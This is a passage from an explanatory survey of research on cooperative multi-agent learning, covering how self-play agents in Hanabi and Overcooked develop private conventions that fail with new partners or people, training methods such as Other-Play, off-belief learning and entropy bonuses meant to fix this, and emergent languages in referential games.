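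Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. A player who learns that one card is red may infer that it is playable, because a teammate would have had little other reason to mention it. A stranger could follow this reasoning, but a learning algorithm gets just as much reward from an arbitrary code.

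*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". One agent that Bard and colleagues trained discarded its fourth card after 37% to 45% of colour hints, whatever the colour, compared with about 10% of its moves overall. Another of their agents used different colours to indicate which card to play.

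The table gives historical average scores for two-player agents from 2019 and 2020. The last column gives scores from cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

| Agent | Year | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2019 | 20.64 | No average given |
| ACHA | 2019 | 22.73 | Much lower, and near zero for some agents |
| BAD | 2019 | 23.92 | No average given |
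| SAD | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 2020 | 24.09 | 17.65 |

Self-play scores have since come close to the maximum. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, averages 24.65 with two players and gets a perfect 25 in 77.5% of games. Forkel and colleagues tested PPO with a small entropy bonus (weight 0.01) in self-play and cross-play.

| Players | Ataraxos, self-play | PPO, self-play | PPO, cross-play |
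|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.86 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.85 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.41 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

The PPO agents performed very well with the partners they had trained with but, in teams of four or five, were almost useless with others. A larger entropy bonus nearly closed this gap, so a shared reward does not inevitably produce it.

A score near zero doesn't mean that the agents understood nothing, because under the official scoring a mismatched team that plays a dozen cards correctly and then loses its last life gets zero. Cross-play scores also depend on how much the training runs differ. The 12 SAD agents that scored 2.52 had four different network designs. A published SAD agent, which Hu and colleagues selected for its good cross-play, averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance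 events in a training run.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of such differences. They trained 30 agents with three methods and tested all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner. This similarity correlated with the score at between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the method. Evidently, much of what the agents had learned was how to play with one particular partner.

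Separate training runs don't always produce different conventions. The Rainbow agents learned nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly using number hints to indicate that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left it few possible conventions. The choice of algorithm therefore affects how predictable the convention is, even when the game and the reward stay the same.

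Agents that coordinate well with each other may still be hard for people to understand. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play with the published SAD agent. The teams averaged 9.15 points, even though they kept the points they had earned when they lost all their lives, which happened in 85% of games. With an agent trained by Other-Play, a modified form of self-play, the same people averaged 15.75. The players were not experts, which would have lowered both scores but can't explain the difference between them.

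### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested cooperative agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. Both see the whole kitchen, so neither needs a code to pass on hidden information, but they still have to coordinate who does what and which way to walk.

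The researchers trained some agents in self-play and others in a small population of agents. They trained a third kind with a human model, a program that had learned to imitate recordings of people playing together. All three kinds then played with a second human model, built from separate recordings. The self-play and population-trained agents did much worse with this model than with their usual partners. Human mistakes explained only part of the loss, because an agent trained directly with the second model did far better.

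In the main test, 60 people each played five kitchen layouts with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the other two agents in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the rest. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when Carroll and colleagues left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they included those games, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The evidence from real people is therefore weaker than the evidence from simulated people.

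The failures looked like conflicts between the agents' habits and people's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved in one direction for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

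### A clash of habits or an unfamiliar kitchen

Another possible explanation is that a self-play agent meets only the situations that it and its copy create. It may fail with people because it has never seen a partner who is slow, makes mistakes or leaves plates in odd places. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main cause, because agents trained in a population should have been more robust but had the same problem, as did a planning program that could calculate a move in any situation. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

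*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten agents per method. The agents played in mixed pairs, and situations saved from those games served as starting points for further self-play. No agent trained with a partner from another run.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training: own partner | Ordinary training: other partners | Added starting points: own partner | Added starting points: other partners |
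|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Wherever ordinary training left a large gap, the added starting points recovered much of the lost score. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in the original Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. The result supports this for agents paired with other agents, but the added starting points came from games with the same partners the agents would later meet, and a designer could not collect such games for partners who are strangers. The study also did not measure how the new agents played with people.

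A toy example from the same paper shows how easily the two causes can be confused. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, an odd-numbered one that lights for one animal and an even-numbered one that lights for the other. Bob can tell the animal from the bulb's number, whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need to agree on a code. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

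Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where only one cook can see which recipe to make. In one of them, self-play agents averaged 154 with their own partners and −55 with others, since wrong deliveries lost points. The added starting points raised these scores only to 156 and −17. The cooks had invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and partners from other runs stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. The added starting points helped more in a kitchen where the cook who knew the recipe could show it by adding the right ingredient to the pot. There, they raised the score with other partners from 36 to 112.

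Each explanation is therefore right for different tasks. When all agents can see everything, an agent mainly needs experience of more situations. Wider experience helps less when one agent has to tell another something, because an unfamiliar partner's signal can mean the opposite of what the agent has learned.

### Why a copy never looks for weaknesses

Zero-sum self-play suffers less from both problems. By the minimax theorem, an opponent's mistakes can't hurt an agent that plays an optimal strategy. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the agent picks a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a branch that could give both players 8 points, but they get only 1, the worst result in the game, if the partner makes a mistake.

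The two objectives also differ in whether they reward exposing an agent's weaknesses during training. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain that an opponent in a zero-sum game gains reward by finding a weakness, which gives the agent a reason to fix it. A cooperative partner loses reward when it triggers a weakness, so it learns to avoid doing so. For example, Gessler and colleagues found that Overcooked agents stopped making progress when people put plates on several counters. A copy of the agent that did this in training would have lost reward and soon stopped, leaving the agent little further chance to learn how to cope.

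Zero-sum self-play encourages agents to search for each other's weaknesses, although the attacks on KataGo showed that this search is incomplete. Designers can't get the same effect in a cooperative game simply by adding an adversary. Lauffer and colleagues describe a partner that is rewarded for lowering the team's score, so it picks an action that loses the team a point whatever the other player does. The other player learns nothing from this sabotage, because no response would have done better.

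### What watching can teach

In the Hanabi tests by Forkel and colleagues, every agent played its most probable action. This made the agents deterministic in practice, so randomness can't explain the low cross-play scores.

In the lever game, someone who has never seen the agents play has log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of uncertainty about which lever they will choose. Watching them play once removes all of that uncertainty, as in the restaurant game.

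Hanabi conventions take longer to learn. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so a code that gives each of the five colours its own meaning has 120 equally good versions. A hint's meaning may also depend on the cards in play. Bard and colleagues suggest letting an agent study ten games its future teammates have played together before it joins them.

Carroll and colleagues describe Overcooked agents that always carried soup out of a cramped kitchen by the same route, even when a person was blocking it. Participants in the experiment worked this out as they played and learned to stand clear. The agents' rigid habits made them easy to predict after a little practice, but people had to do all the adapting.

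## Training cooperative agents that strangers can understand

An agent trained by ordinary self-play develops arbitrary habits that a new partner has to learn by watching it. Several training methods are designed to prevent these habits so that independently trained agents can cooperate the first time they interact, which is called zero-shot coordination.

### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play for games in which the designer knows that some labels are interchangeable. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi. Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), the expected return when two players use the two halves of one joint policy. Other-Play instead maximizes

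E_{φ∼Φ} J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where Φ is the set of symmetries, all equally likely. The agent still trains with its own policy as a partner, but the training program shuffles the partner's labels before each game.

In the lever game, this makes the odd lever the best choice. In the game where Alice tells Bob whether a pet is a cat or a dog, a private code now averages zero points, while showing Bob the pet earns 7 under either labelling.

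Relabelling both players' policies in the same way doesn't change their score, so a policy's Other-Play score equals the score of two players who each apply their own random relabelling to it. Two developers are in this position when their training runs break ties independently. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different learning rule, and that no other stable pair of rules scores higher. They assume that the developers share no outside cues that would help them break ties in the same way.

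In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 permutations of the colours. An outsider who knew a colour code except for which colour had which meaning could therefore face up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of uncertainty. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and that of the SAD agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores fell by less than 0.05 in both cases.

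Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on telling the colours apart. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't break this code because it treats them all alike, but a stranger would be very unlikely to guess it. The designer also has to know the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy for a card game and much harder for a kitchen or a road.

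### Reading the past as if it were random

A private code works only if the partner draws conclusions from an agent's choice of action. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control those conclusions directly. Their agent learns a policy π₁ while assuming that everyone has followed a fixed policy π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on. If τⁱ is everything player i has seen and done, the value of action a is

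Q(a | τⁱ) = E_{τ∼B(π₀, τⁱ)} [ R(τ, a) + V^{π₁}(τ′) ].

Here B(π₀, τⁱ) is what player i should believe about τ, the full state of the game, if π₀ had produced all the past actions. R is the immediate reward, τ′ is the situation that follows, and V^{π₁} is the expected return from τ′ under π₁.

The usual choice for π₀ is a policy that acts at random. A red hint from a random player still shows that the card is red, because the rules guarantee it, but it gives no reason to think the card is playable. Hu and colleagues call a policy grounded if it relies only on information that the rules guarantee.

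Their version of the Cat and Dog game deducts 5 points for revealing the pet, instead of the 3 in the version described earlier. Alice can also earn 1 point by ending the game, and Bob can earn half a point by declining to guess. If Bob treats Alice's signal as random, a cat and a dog remain equally likely, and guessing earns (1/2)(10) + (1/2)(−10) = 0 on average. He therefore declines, and Alice can work out each result in advance.

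| Alice's action | Bob's response | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Signal "on" or "off" | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| End the game | None | 1 |
| Reveal the pet | Guesses correctly | 10 − 5 = 5 |

She reveals the pet, which guarantees a score of 5. The researchers trained ten pairs by each method and then mixed the partners. The off-belief agents scored 5 in every combination, while the self-play agents scored 10 in about half of the combinations and -10 in the others.

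Hu and colleagues prove that in a turn-based game of limited length, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ if the agent uses a fixed formula to give better actions higher probabilities, instead of always taking the best one. Separate runs that start from the same π₀ and carry out the calculation exactly therefore produce the same policy. Hu and colleagues also prove that when π₀ is random, π₁ approaches the best possible grounded policy as the formula gets closer to always choosing the best action.

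A unique solution can still be a poor one. If two friends trying to meet choose between two restaurants simultaneously, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either restaurant. The designer can restore uniqueness by treating one friend as moving first, without the other seeing the choice. But the second friend then assumes the first chose at random and has no reason to favour either restaurant, so both choose at random and meet half of the time.

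Designers can bring conventions back in a controlled way by repeating the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it can infer that a partner's hint probably concerns a useful card. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Since every training run starts from the same random policy, the runs should arrive at the same conventions.

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives each agent's score when paired with Clone Bot, a program that learned to imitate recorded games between people.

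| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (the 2020 SAD agents) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 points without conventions. It knows for certain the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards it plays. The higher levels rely more on inference when choosing cards to play, and they also do better when paired with the agent that imitates human play. Evidently, agents can use conventions and still cooperate with strangers, if a stranger could work out those conventions by reasoning from a common starting point.

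The Other-Play row shows that a high cross-play score can be misleading. Other-Play agents understood one another much better than the k-level agents did, but they scored far lower with Clone Bot. Agents from separate runs of one algorithm tend to settle on similar codes because they share that algorithm. In these experiments, Other-Play agents always learned to use number hints to mean "play this card".

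### Levels of reasoning

K-level training starts from the same random policy, but each level learns the best response to the one below it. Level 1 responds to a random player, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. The agent therefore assumes that its partner's future actions, as well as its past ones, come from the level below. In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Alice expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet. Revealing it would lose her 5 points with no benefit, so she ends the game and takes 1 point. In the off-belief experiments, the higher levels then adopted arbitrary codes and never learned to reveal the pet.

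Early results in Hanabi were poor. Hu and colleagues tried five levels in 2020, and none averaged more than 2.5 points in cross-play. They noted afterwards that the method had to fail in the lever game. With a random partner, each of the nine full-value levers earns an average of 0.1, and the other lever earns 0.09. Level 1 therefore picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and the higher levels make the same choice.

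The k-level agents in the table did much better. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) then found that training all the levels at the same time gave competitive results, including when the agents were paired with a program that imitates people. Training an additional agent as a best response alongside the levels improved the results further. K-level training does not need a list of symmetries, but the lever game shows that it does not generally protect against arbitrary choices.

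### Partners that differ, and partners that sabotage

A designer can also prepare an agent for strangers by training it with partners that follow many different conventions. The difficulty is to produce partners that really differ. A method called adversarial diversity trains m policies together and rewards each for doing well with its own partner and badly with the others:

J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (λ / (m − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} J(πᵢ, πⱼ),

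where λ sets how much a low cross-play score is worth. Lauffer and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a small game with a shared payoff.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The game has two sensible conventions, A with C and B with E. Action D is worse than C whatever the other player does. If the first pair switches from C to D, its own score falls by 0.1, and the score when B meets a partner from this pair falls from 0 to −1. With λ at 0.25, the value Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, the switch raises the total objective by 0.15. The training therefore rewards a pair for choosing a bad action just to look different.

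The same thing happened in a small Overcooked kitchen. Agents trained with adversarial diversity scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The second score was low because an agent that met a partner from the other pair stood in front of the plates so that nobody could serve soup, although the gap looked like evidence of incompatible conventions. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an earlier method designed to prevent such sabotage, behaved the same way and scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others.

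In November 2025, Lauffer and colleagues published a fix called rational policy gradient. It requires each policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out D. Each agent trains only to maximise the reward it shares with a partner called the manipulator. The manipulator has the adversarial goal, but can pursue it only by changing how it plays to influence what the agent learns. To do this, it calculates how its behaviour will affect the agent's next learning steps. The designer discards the manipulators after training.

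With this change, the agents in the small kitchen scored 240 both with their own partners and with others. That kitchen evidently allowed little variation in conventions, and the earlier diversity had been almost entirely sabotage. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, the new agents worked nearly perfectly with partners from every training method in the test. Ordinary self-play agents often scored close to zero with partners from other methods.

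The method can also search for weaknesses in a finished agent. Lauffer and colleagues trained a partner to lower a self-play agent's score, while still requiring the partner to play sensibly with some other agent. The score fell from its usual 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent relied on cooks passing each other clockwise, but the new partner went counterclockwise, which would have worked equally well with a cook who did the same.

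Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training always produces policies that satisfy the requirement, and their training took about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity. They also tested their agents with other programs rather than people. An agent trained on many conventions can adapt to a stranger, so the stranger has to adapt less, but this training doesn't reward the agent for being easy to understand.

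### More randomness in training, fewer private codes

Forkel and colleagues found a much simpler remedy, which is to raise the entropy bonus in ordinary self-play. The guessing game shows why this can work. Suppose again that Alice can only signal and Bob must guess, and let x and y be the amounts by which they lean towards one of the two codes. Adding an entropy bonus of weight τ, in the same units of 10 points, changes the updates near x = y = 0 to

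x′ = (1 − 4ητ)x + 4ηy and y′ = (1 − 4ητ)y + 4ηx.

Adding them gives

x′ + y′ = (1 + 4η(1 − τ))(x + y).

If τ is above 1, any shared leaning now shrinks at every step, and neither code can get started.

The players would then signal and guess at random, which is useless in this reduced game. Forkel and colleagues also trained agents on the full game, where Alice can reveal the pet, with bonuses of 8.1 to 8.5 points. The agents still chose quite randomly, but Alice's most probable action was to reveal the pet, and Bob's was then to name it correctly. If all agents always take their most probable action after training, any pair from these runs earns 7 points.

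Forkel and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their experimental results. It covers any cooperative game of this kind with a finite number of steps, as long as the policy is a table with a separate entry for every history. When the weight on entropy is above some finite threshold, exact gradient ascent in infinitely small steps converges to the same policy from every starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries. An earlier version of the paper extended this result to the larger, noisy steps used in real training, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now call the extension a conjecture.

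The theorem applies when the bonus rewards only randomness in the agent's current choice. If it also rewards reaching situations where the agent can be more random later, as in the standard maximum-entropy objective, a large bonus can give agents a new reason to settle on an arbitrary code.

The evidence for neural networks is experimental. The table gives average Hanabi scores for PPO agents trained with bonus weights above the earlier 0.01. That earlier weight had led to cross-play scores as low as 0.3.

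| Players | Entropy weight | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Each row is based on only four or five training runs, but the differences from the earlier cross-play scores are very large. With two players, the larger bonus lowered the self-play score by only 0.03, and its cross-play score beat the previous best of 24.30, set by a method derived from off-belief learning. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Networks that kept only their latest observation needed a much larger bonus before separate runs produced compatible strategies.

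A large bonus can also eliminate good conventions along with arbitrary ones. If revealing the pet lowers the score by 8 points, the best policy that respects the game's symmetry still reveals it and earns 2 points. But when the bonus is large enough to prevent the agents from developing a code, Bob is too likely to guess wrong even after seeing the pet, so Alice ends the game for 1 point instead. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from separate training runs agreed only when the bonus was so large that they could no longer learn to play well.

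Even when separate training runs produce the same strategy, the agents may not cooperate well with agents trained by other methods. Lauffer and colleagues found that self-play agents trained with a large entropy bonus often converged on one strategy in simple Overcooked kitchens, but scored close to zero when paired with agents trained by other methods. In one kitchen, agents trained with a large bonus could not work with those trained with a small one. Entropy regularization makes it easier to predict which behaviour training will produce, but an outsider may still find that behaviour hard to interpret.

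### The convention gap

Cross-play scores show that partners misunderstood each other, without showing how much meaning their actions carried. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. Before each play of a card, they calculate the probability that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. Averaged over N plays,

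convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it did not.

In the paper's example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The next cards the team needs in those colours are the red 2 and the blue 4. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, and three of them are playable, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards more than 3/8 of the time, the gap is positive.

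Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to recorded games between people, recorded games between people and three programs, and simulated games between rule-based programs. They also ran five levels of off-belief agents.

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
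| Rule-based AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The human pairs often did not play the card with the lowest predicted probability of failure. If they always had, 15.6% of their plays would have failed instead of 5.3%. An observer who knew the rules and read every hint literally would have thought many of their choices reckless.

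The rule-based programs mostly avoided risk, and 82% of their plays were certain to succeed on the literal evidence. Their gap is close to zero largely because the measure can't detect a gap on such plays. The off-belief agents took more literal risk at each level, and those at level 2 and above failed less than half as often as those at level 1.

People's results depended heavily on which program they played with. The software picked one of three partners at random for each game. Outer gave hints that revealed a lot of information. Intentional chose hints to prompt a specific next action from the person. Full did the same, and also interpreted the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

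| AI partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

Outer's hints ruled out 39% of the possibilities across the person's hand, compared with about 36% for Full and Intentional. But only 43.5% of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% after hints from the other two. This suggests that people took a hint as advice to play the card, whatever other information it gave. Outer gave them more information but was harder to understand because it used hints in a way they didn't expect.

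Two participants made 53% of the human plays with AI partners, so the pooled figures depend heavily on them. But the contrast held when the researchers left those two out, and when they compared each person's results across different partners.

Fukushima and colleagues warn that a positive gap does not prove that players share a convention. They prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game shows, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. If a gap lasts even though the first two conditions hold, the partner's choices must have carried extra information, but a partner's preference for hinting playable cards is enough to cause this. In their simulations, a program that always played the card its partner had just hinted reached a gap of +15.5 points. A gap near zero is also inconclusive, because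 positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) broke the gap down by situation. Much of people's play resembled that of the off-belief agents, and in the situations where both groups used conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. The two groups differed mainly on hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. When people acted on a colour hint of this kind, their gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level 5. People also acted on such hints about nine times as often as level 5 did.

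Such hints are presumably hard to work out from the rules alone. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so a newcomer could learn them by reading. Level 5 did not learn this use of hints, even though it scores more than the average human pair in these games (24.16 against 18.52), so an agent can evidently play well without knowing human conventions.

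### What people make of their partners

In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues found that people preferred rule-based partners in Hanabi to learned ones, although the teams scored about the same, according to Fukushima and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best rule-based agent at the time averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of people on a popular website averaged 17.

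*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial. Each of 241 people played four games with one program and four with another, without knowing which programs they were, and rated each partner on trust, teamwork and predictability. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to learned partners as such. An Other-Play agent had the best average score with a wide range of other programs, but people gave it low ratings, similar to those of the rule-based SmartBot.

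The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated their partner (0.20, excluding a program that moved at random). A partner's average score with unrelated programs had no significant correlation with its ratings. People reacted badly to moves that made no sense given the available evidence. Of the cards they flagged as questionable just after their partner played them, 43% were cards the partner should have known were unplayable.

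Partners that used a wider variety of actions also received better ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. Variety here means the entropy of an agent's actions over whole games, regardless of the situation. An agent can hint, play and discard about equally often and still be easy to predict at each turn, so the result doesn't mean that people like unpredictable partners. Siu and colleagues expect that people might prefer less variety in a repetitive job such as factory work. The trial included only eight programs, and they differed in many ways at once, so none of these correlations can show what caused the ratings.

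Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have built substitutes. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides programs that imitate people, based on a large collection of human Hanabi games, and ranks agents by how well they score with these programs. In a separate contest, agents predict human moves and are scored on how improbable they rated the actual moves, on average. The benchmark gives everyone the same simulated partners, but the paper acknowledges that only games with real people can fully validate the imitations. One likely weakness, which Siu and colleagues point out, is that games between people probably don't show how someone plays after losing trust in a partner, so a program trained on them can't learn to imitate that.

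### What a shared reward leaves out

A shared reward measures only how well the team does, so a private code can earn as much as one that strangers understand. To get behaviour that strangers can understand, designers have to add something that lowers the reward for using a private code or prevents one from forming. Other-Play trains an agent with a partner whose labels differ, and off-belief learning fixes how agents interpret past actions. A large entropy bonus adds noise that masks small accidental patterns early in training, before they can develop into a code.

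With these additions, separately trained agents can agree with one another, but people bring expectations that are not in the rules of the game. They expect a hinted card to be playable, and some have studied a published set of conventions. An agent can learn such expectations from records of human play or from instruction, or a designer can write them into its rules, as with Intentional. The best off-belief agent in the 2021 comparison still averaged about 7 points less with the agent that imitates human play than with agents of its own kind. Hu and colleagues note that people discard cards as predictably as possible for their partners and adjust to each other during a game, neither of which their method captures.

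How much an agent's score with its own partner falls when it is trained to be understood by strangers depends on the task. In two-player Hanabi, the larger entropy bonus lowered the score by 0.03 points out of 25. In Cat and Dog with a penalty of 5 for revealing the pet, an agent that strangers can understand scores half as much with its own partner as one that uses a private code, so a developer who looks only at self-play scores would reject the agent that strangers can understand.

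## Languages that agents invent under shared and opposed goals

Agents can learn to communicate with symbols that, unlike hints in Hanabi, have no meaning when training starts. Researchers call the resulting codes emergent languages. Most experiments give the agents a shared reward. When the agents' interests conflict, theory predicts vaguer messages, and some agents with selfish rewards have learned to send nothing useful.

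### How a code arises from reward

The usual experiment is a referential game, a version of Lewis's signalling game played by two neural networks, a speaker and a listener. According to *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), the speaker describes an object with a sequence of symbols, the listener tries to pick it out from several candidates, and both earn a reward if the pick is right. In some versions the listener has no candidates and must reconstruct the object's description from the message.

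A code develops from small chance events early in training, as Alice and Bob's did for cats and dogs. The reward depends only on the listener's pick, so a code that no person could understand earns as much reward as plain English.

Suppose the objects come in four colours, four shapes and four styles, and each message has three symbols from an alphabet of four. There are then 64 objects and 64 possible messages, so 64! (about 10⁸⁹) codes give each object its own message. In a code built more like human language, one position would always give the colour, another the shape and the third the style. Only 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 codes work this way. These counts show how little the reward alone favours structure, though they are not odds, because training doesn't choose among codes with equal probability.

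Linguists call this kind of structure compositionality. In a compositional code, the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. An observer who knows that a code is compositional can work it out from a few well-chosen examples and predict the message for an object the agents have never discussed. If every object has an arbitrary message, the observer has to see at least 63 of the 64.

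The symbols may not stand for categories that people use. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor* describes an experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which networks trained on photographs could use the same code to communicate about blobs of random noise. So a symbol that usually accompanied pictures of dogs might have referred to some low-level feature of the image.

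### Codes that work but are hard to read

The 64 objects come from *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017). In their game, a questioner has to name two attributes of a hidden object, such as its colour and shape. An answerer sees the object but doesn't know which attributes the questioner needs. Each sends one symbol in each of two rounds. Each agent gains 1 if the questioner gets both attributes right and loses 10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

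| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. A filled red triangle could be "14, 31" or "40, 1". The agents still did not develop a human-like code when the alphabets were cut to one question symbol per attribute and one answer symbol per value, although these sizes should have suited one. Instead, the meaning of an answer changed with the question and the round.

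Kottur and colleagues then cut the answerer's alphabet to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so it could not tell one round from another. The agents learned to use X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style, and "1" in reply to X always meant blue. With this key, the researchers could predict a plausible conversation about an object the agents had never seen. The reward was the same in all three versions, so the structure came from the limits on alphabet and memory.

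These limits do not guarantee a structured code. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, trained agents ten times under the most restrictive conditions. The agents averaged 45.6% on new objects, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, so the 74.4% looks like the result of a good run.

Emergent codes can also break patterns found in every human language studied. People use short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker and a listener on 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, from an alphabet of 40. The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each input or word occurs.

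| Code | Average message or word length |
|---|---|
| Most efficient possible | 2.29 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Trained networks, with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Trained networks, no penalty | 29.40 |

The speaker networks sent messages of nearly the maximum length for all inputs, and the most common inputs got the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even before training, listener networks responded more distinctly to the kind of long messages that trained speakers send, which makes those messages easier to tell apart. Training didn't penalize length, so the speaker had no incentive to shorten its messages. With a penalty for length, common inputs got shorter messages, though fewer training runs succeeded.

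An outsider who tried to break the original code by matching short messages to common meanings would fail, because common meanings had the longer messages. The preference for length may be specific to LSTMs, an older type of network, but it shows that a feature of the listener unrelated to the task can shape a code.

### New meanings without a readable structure

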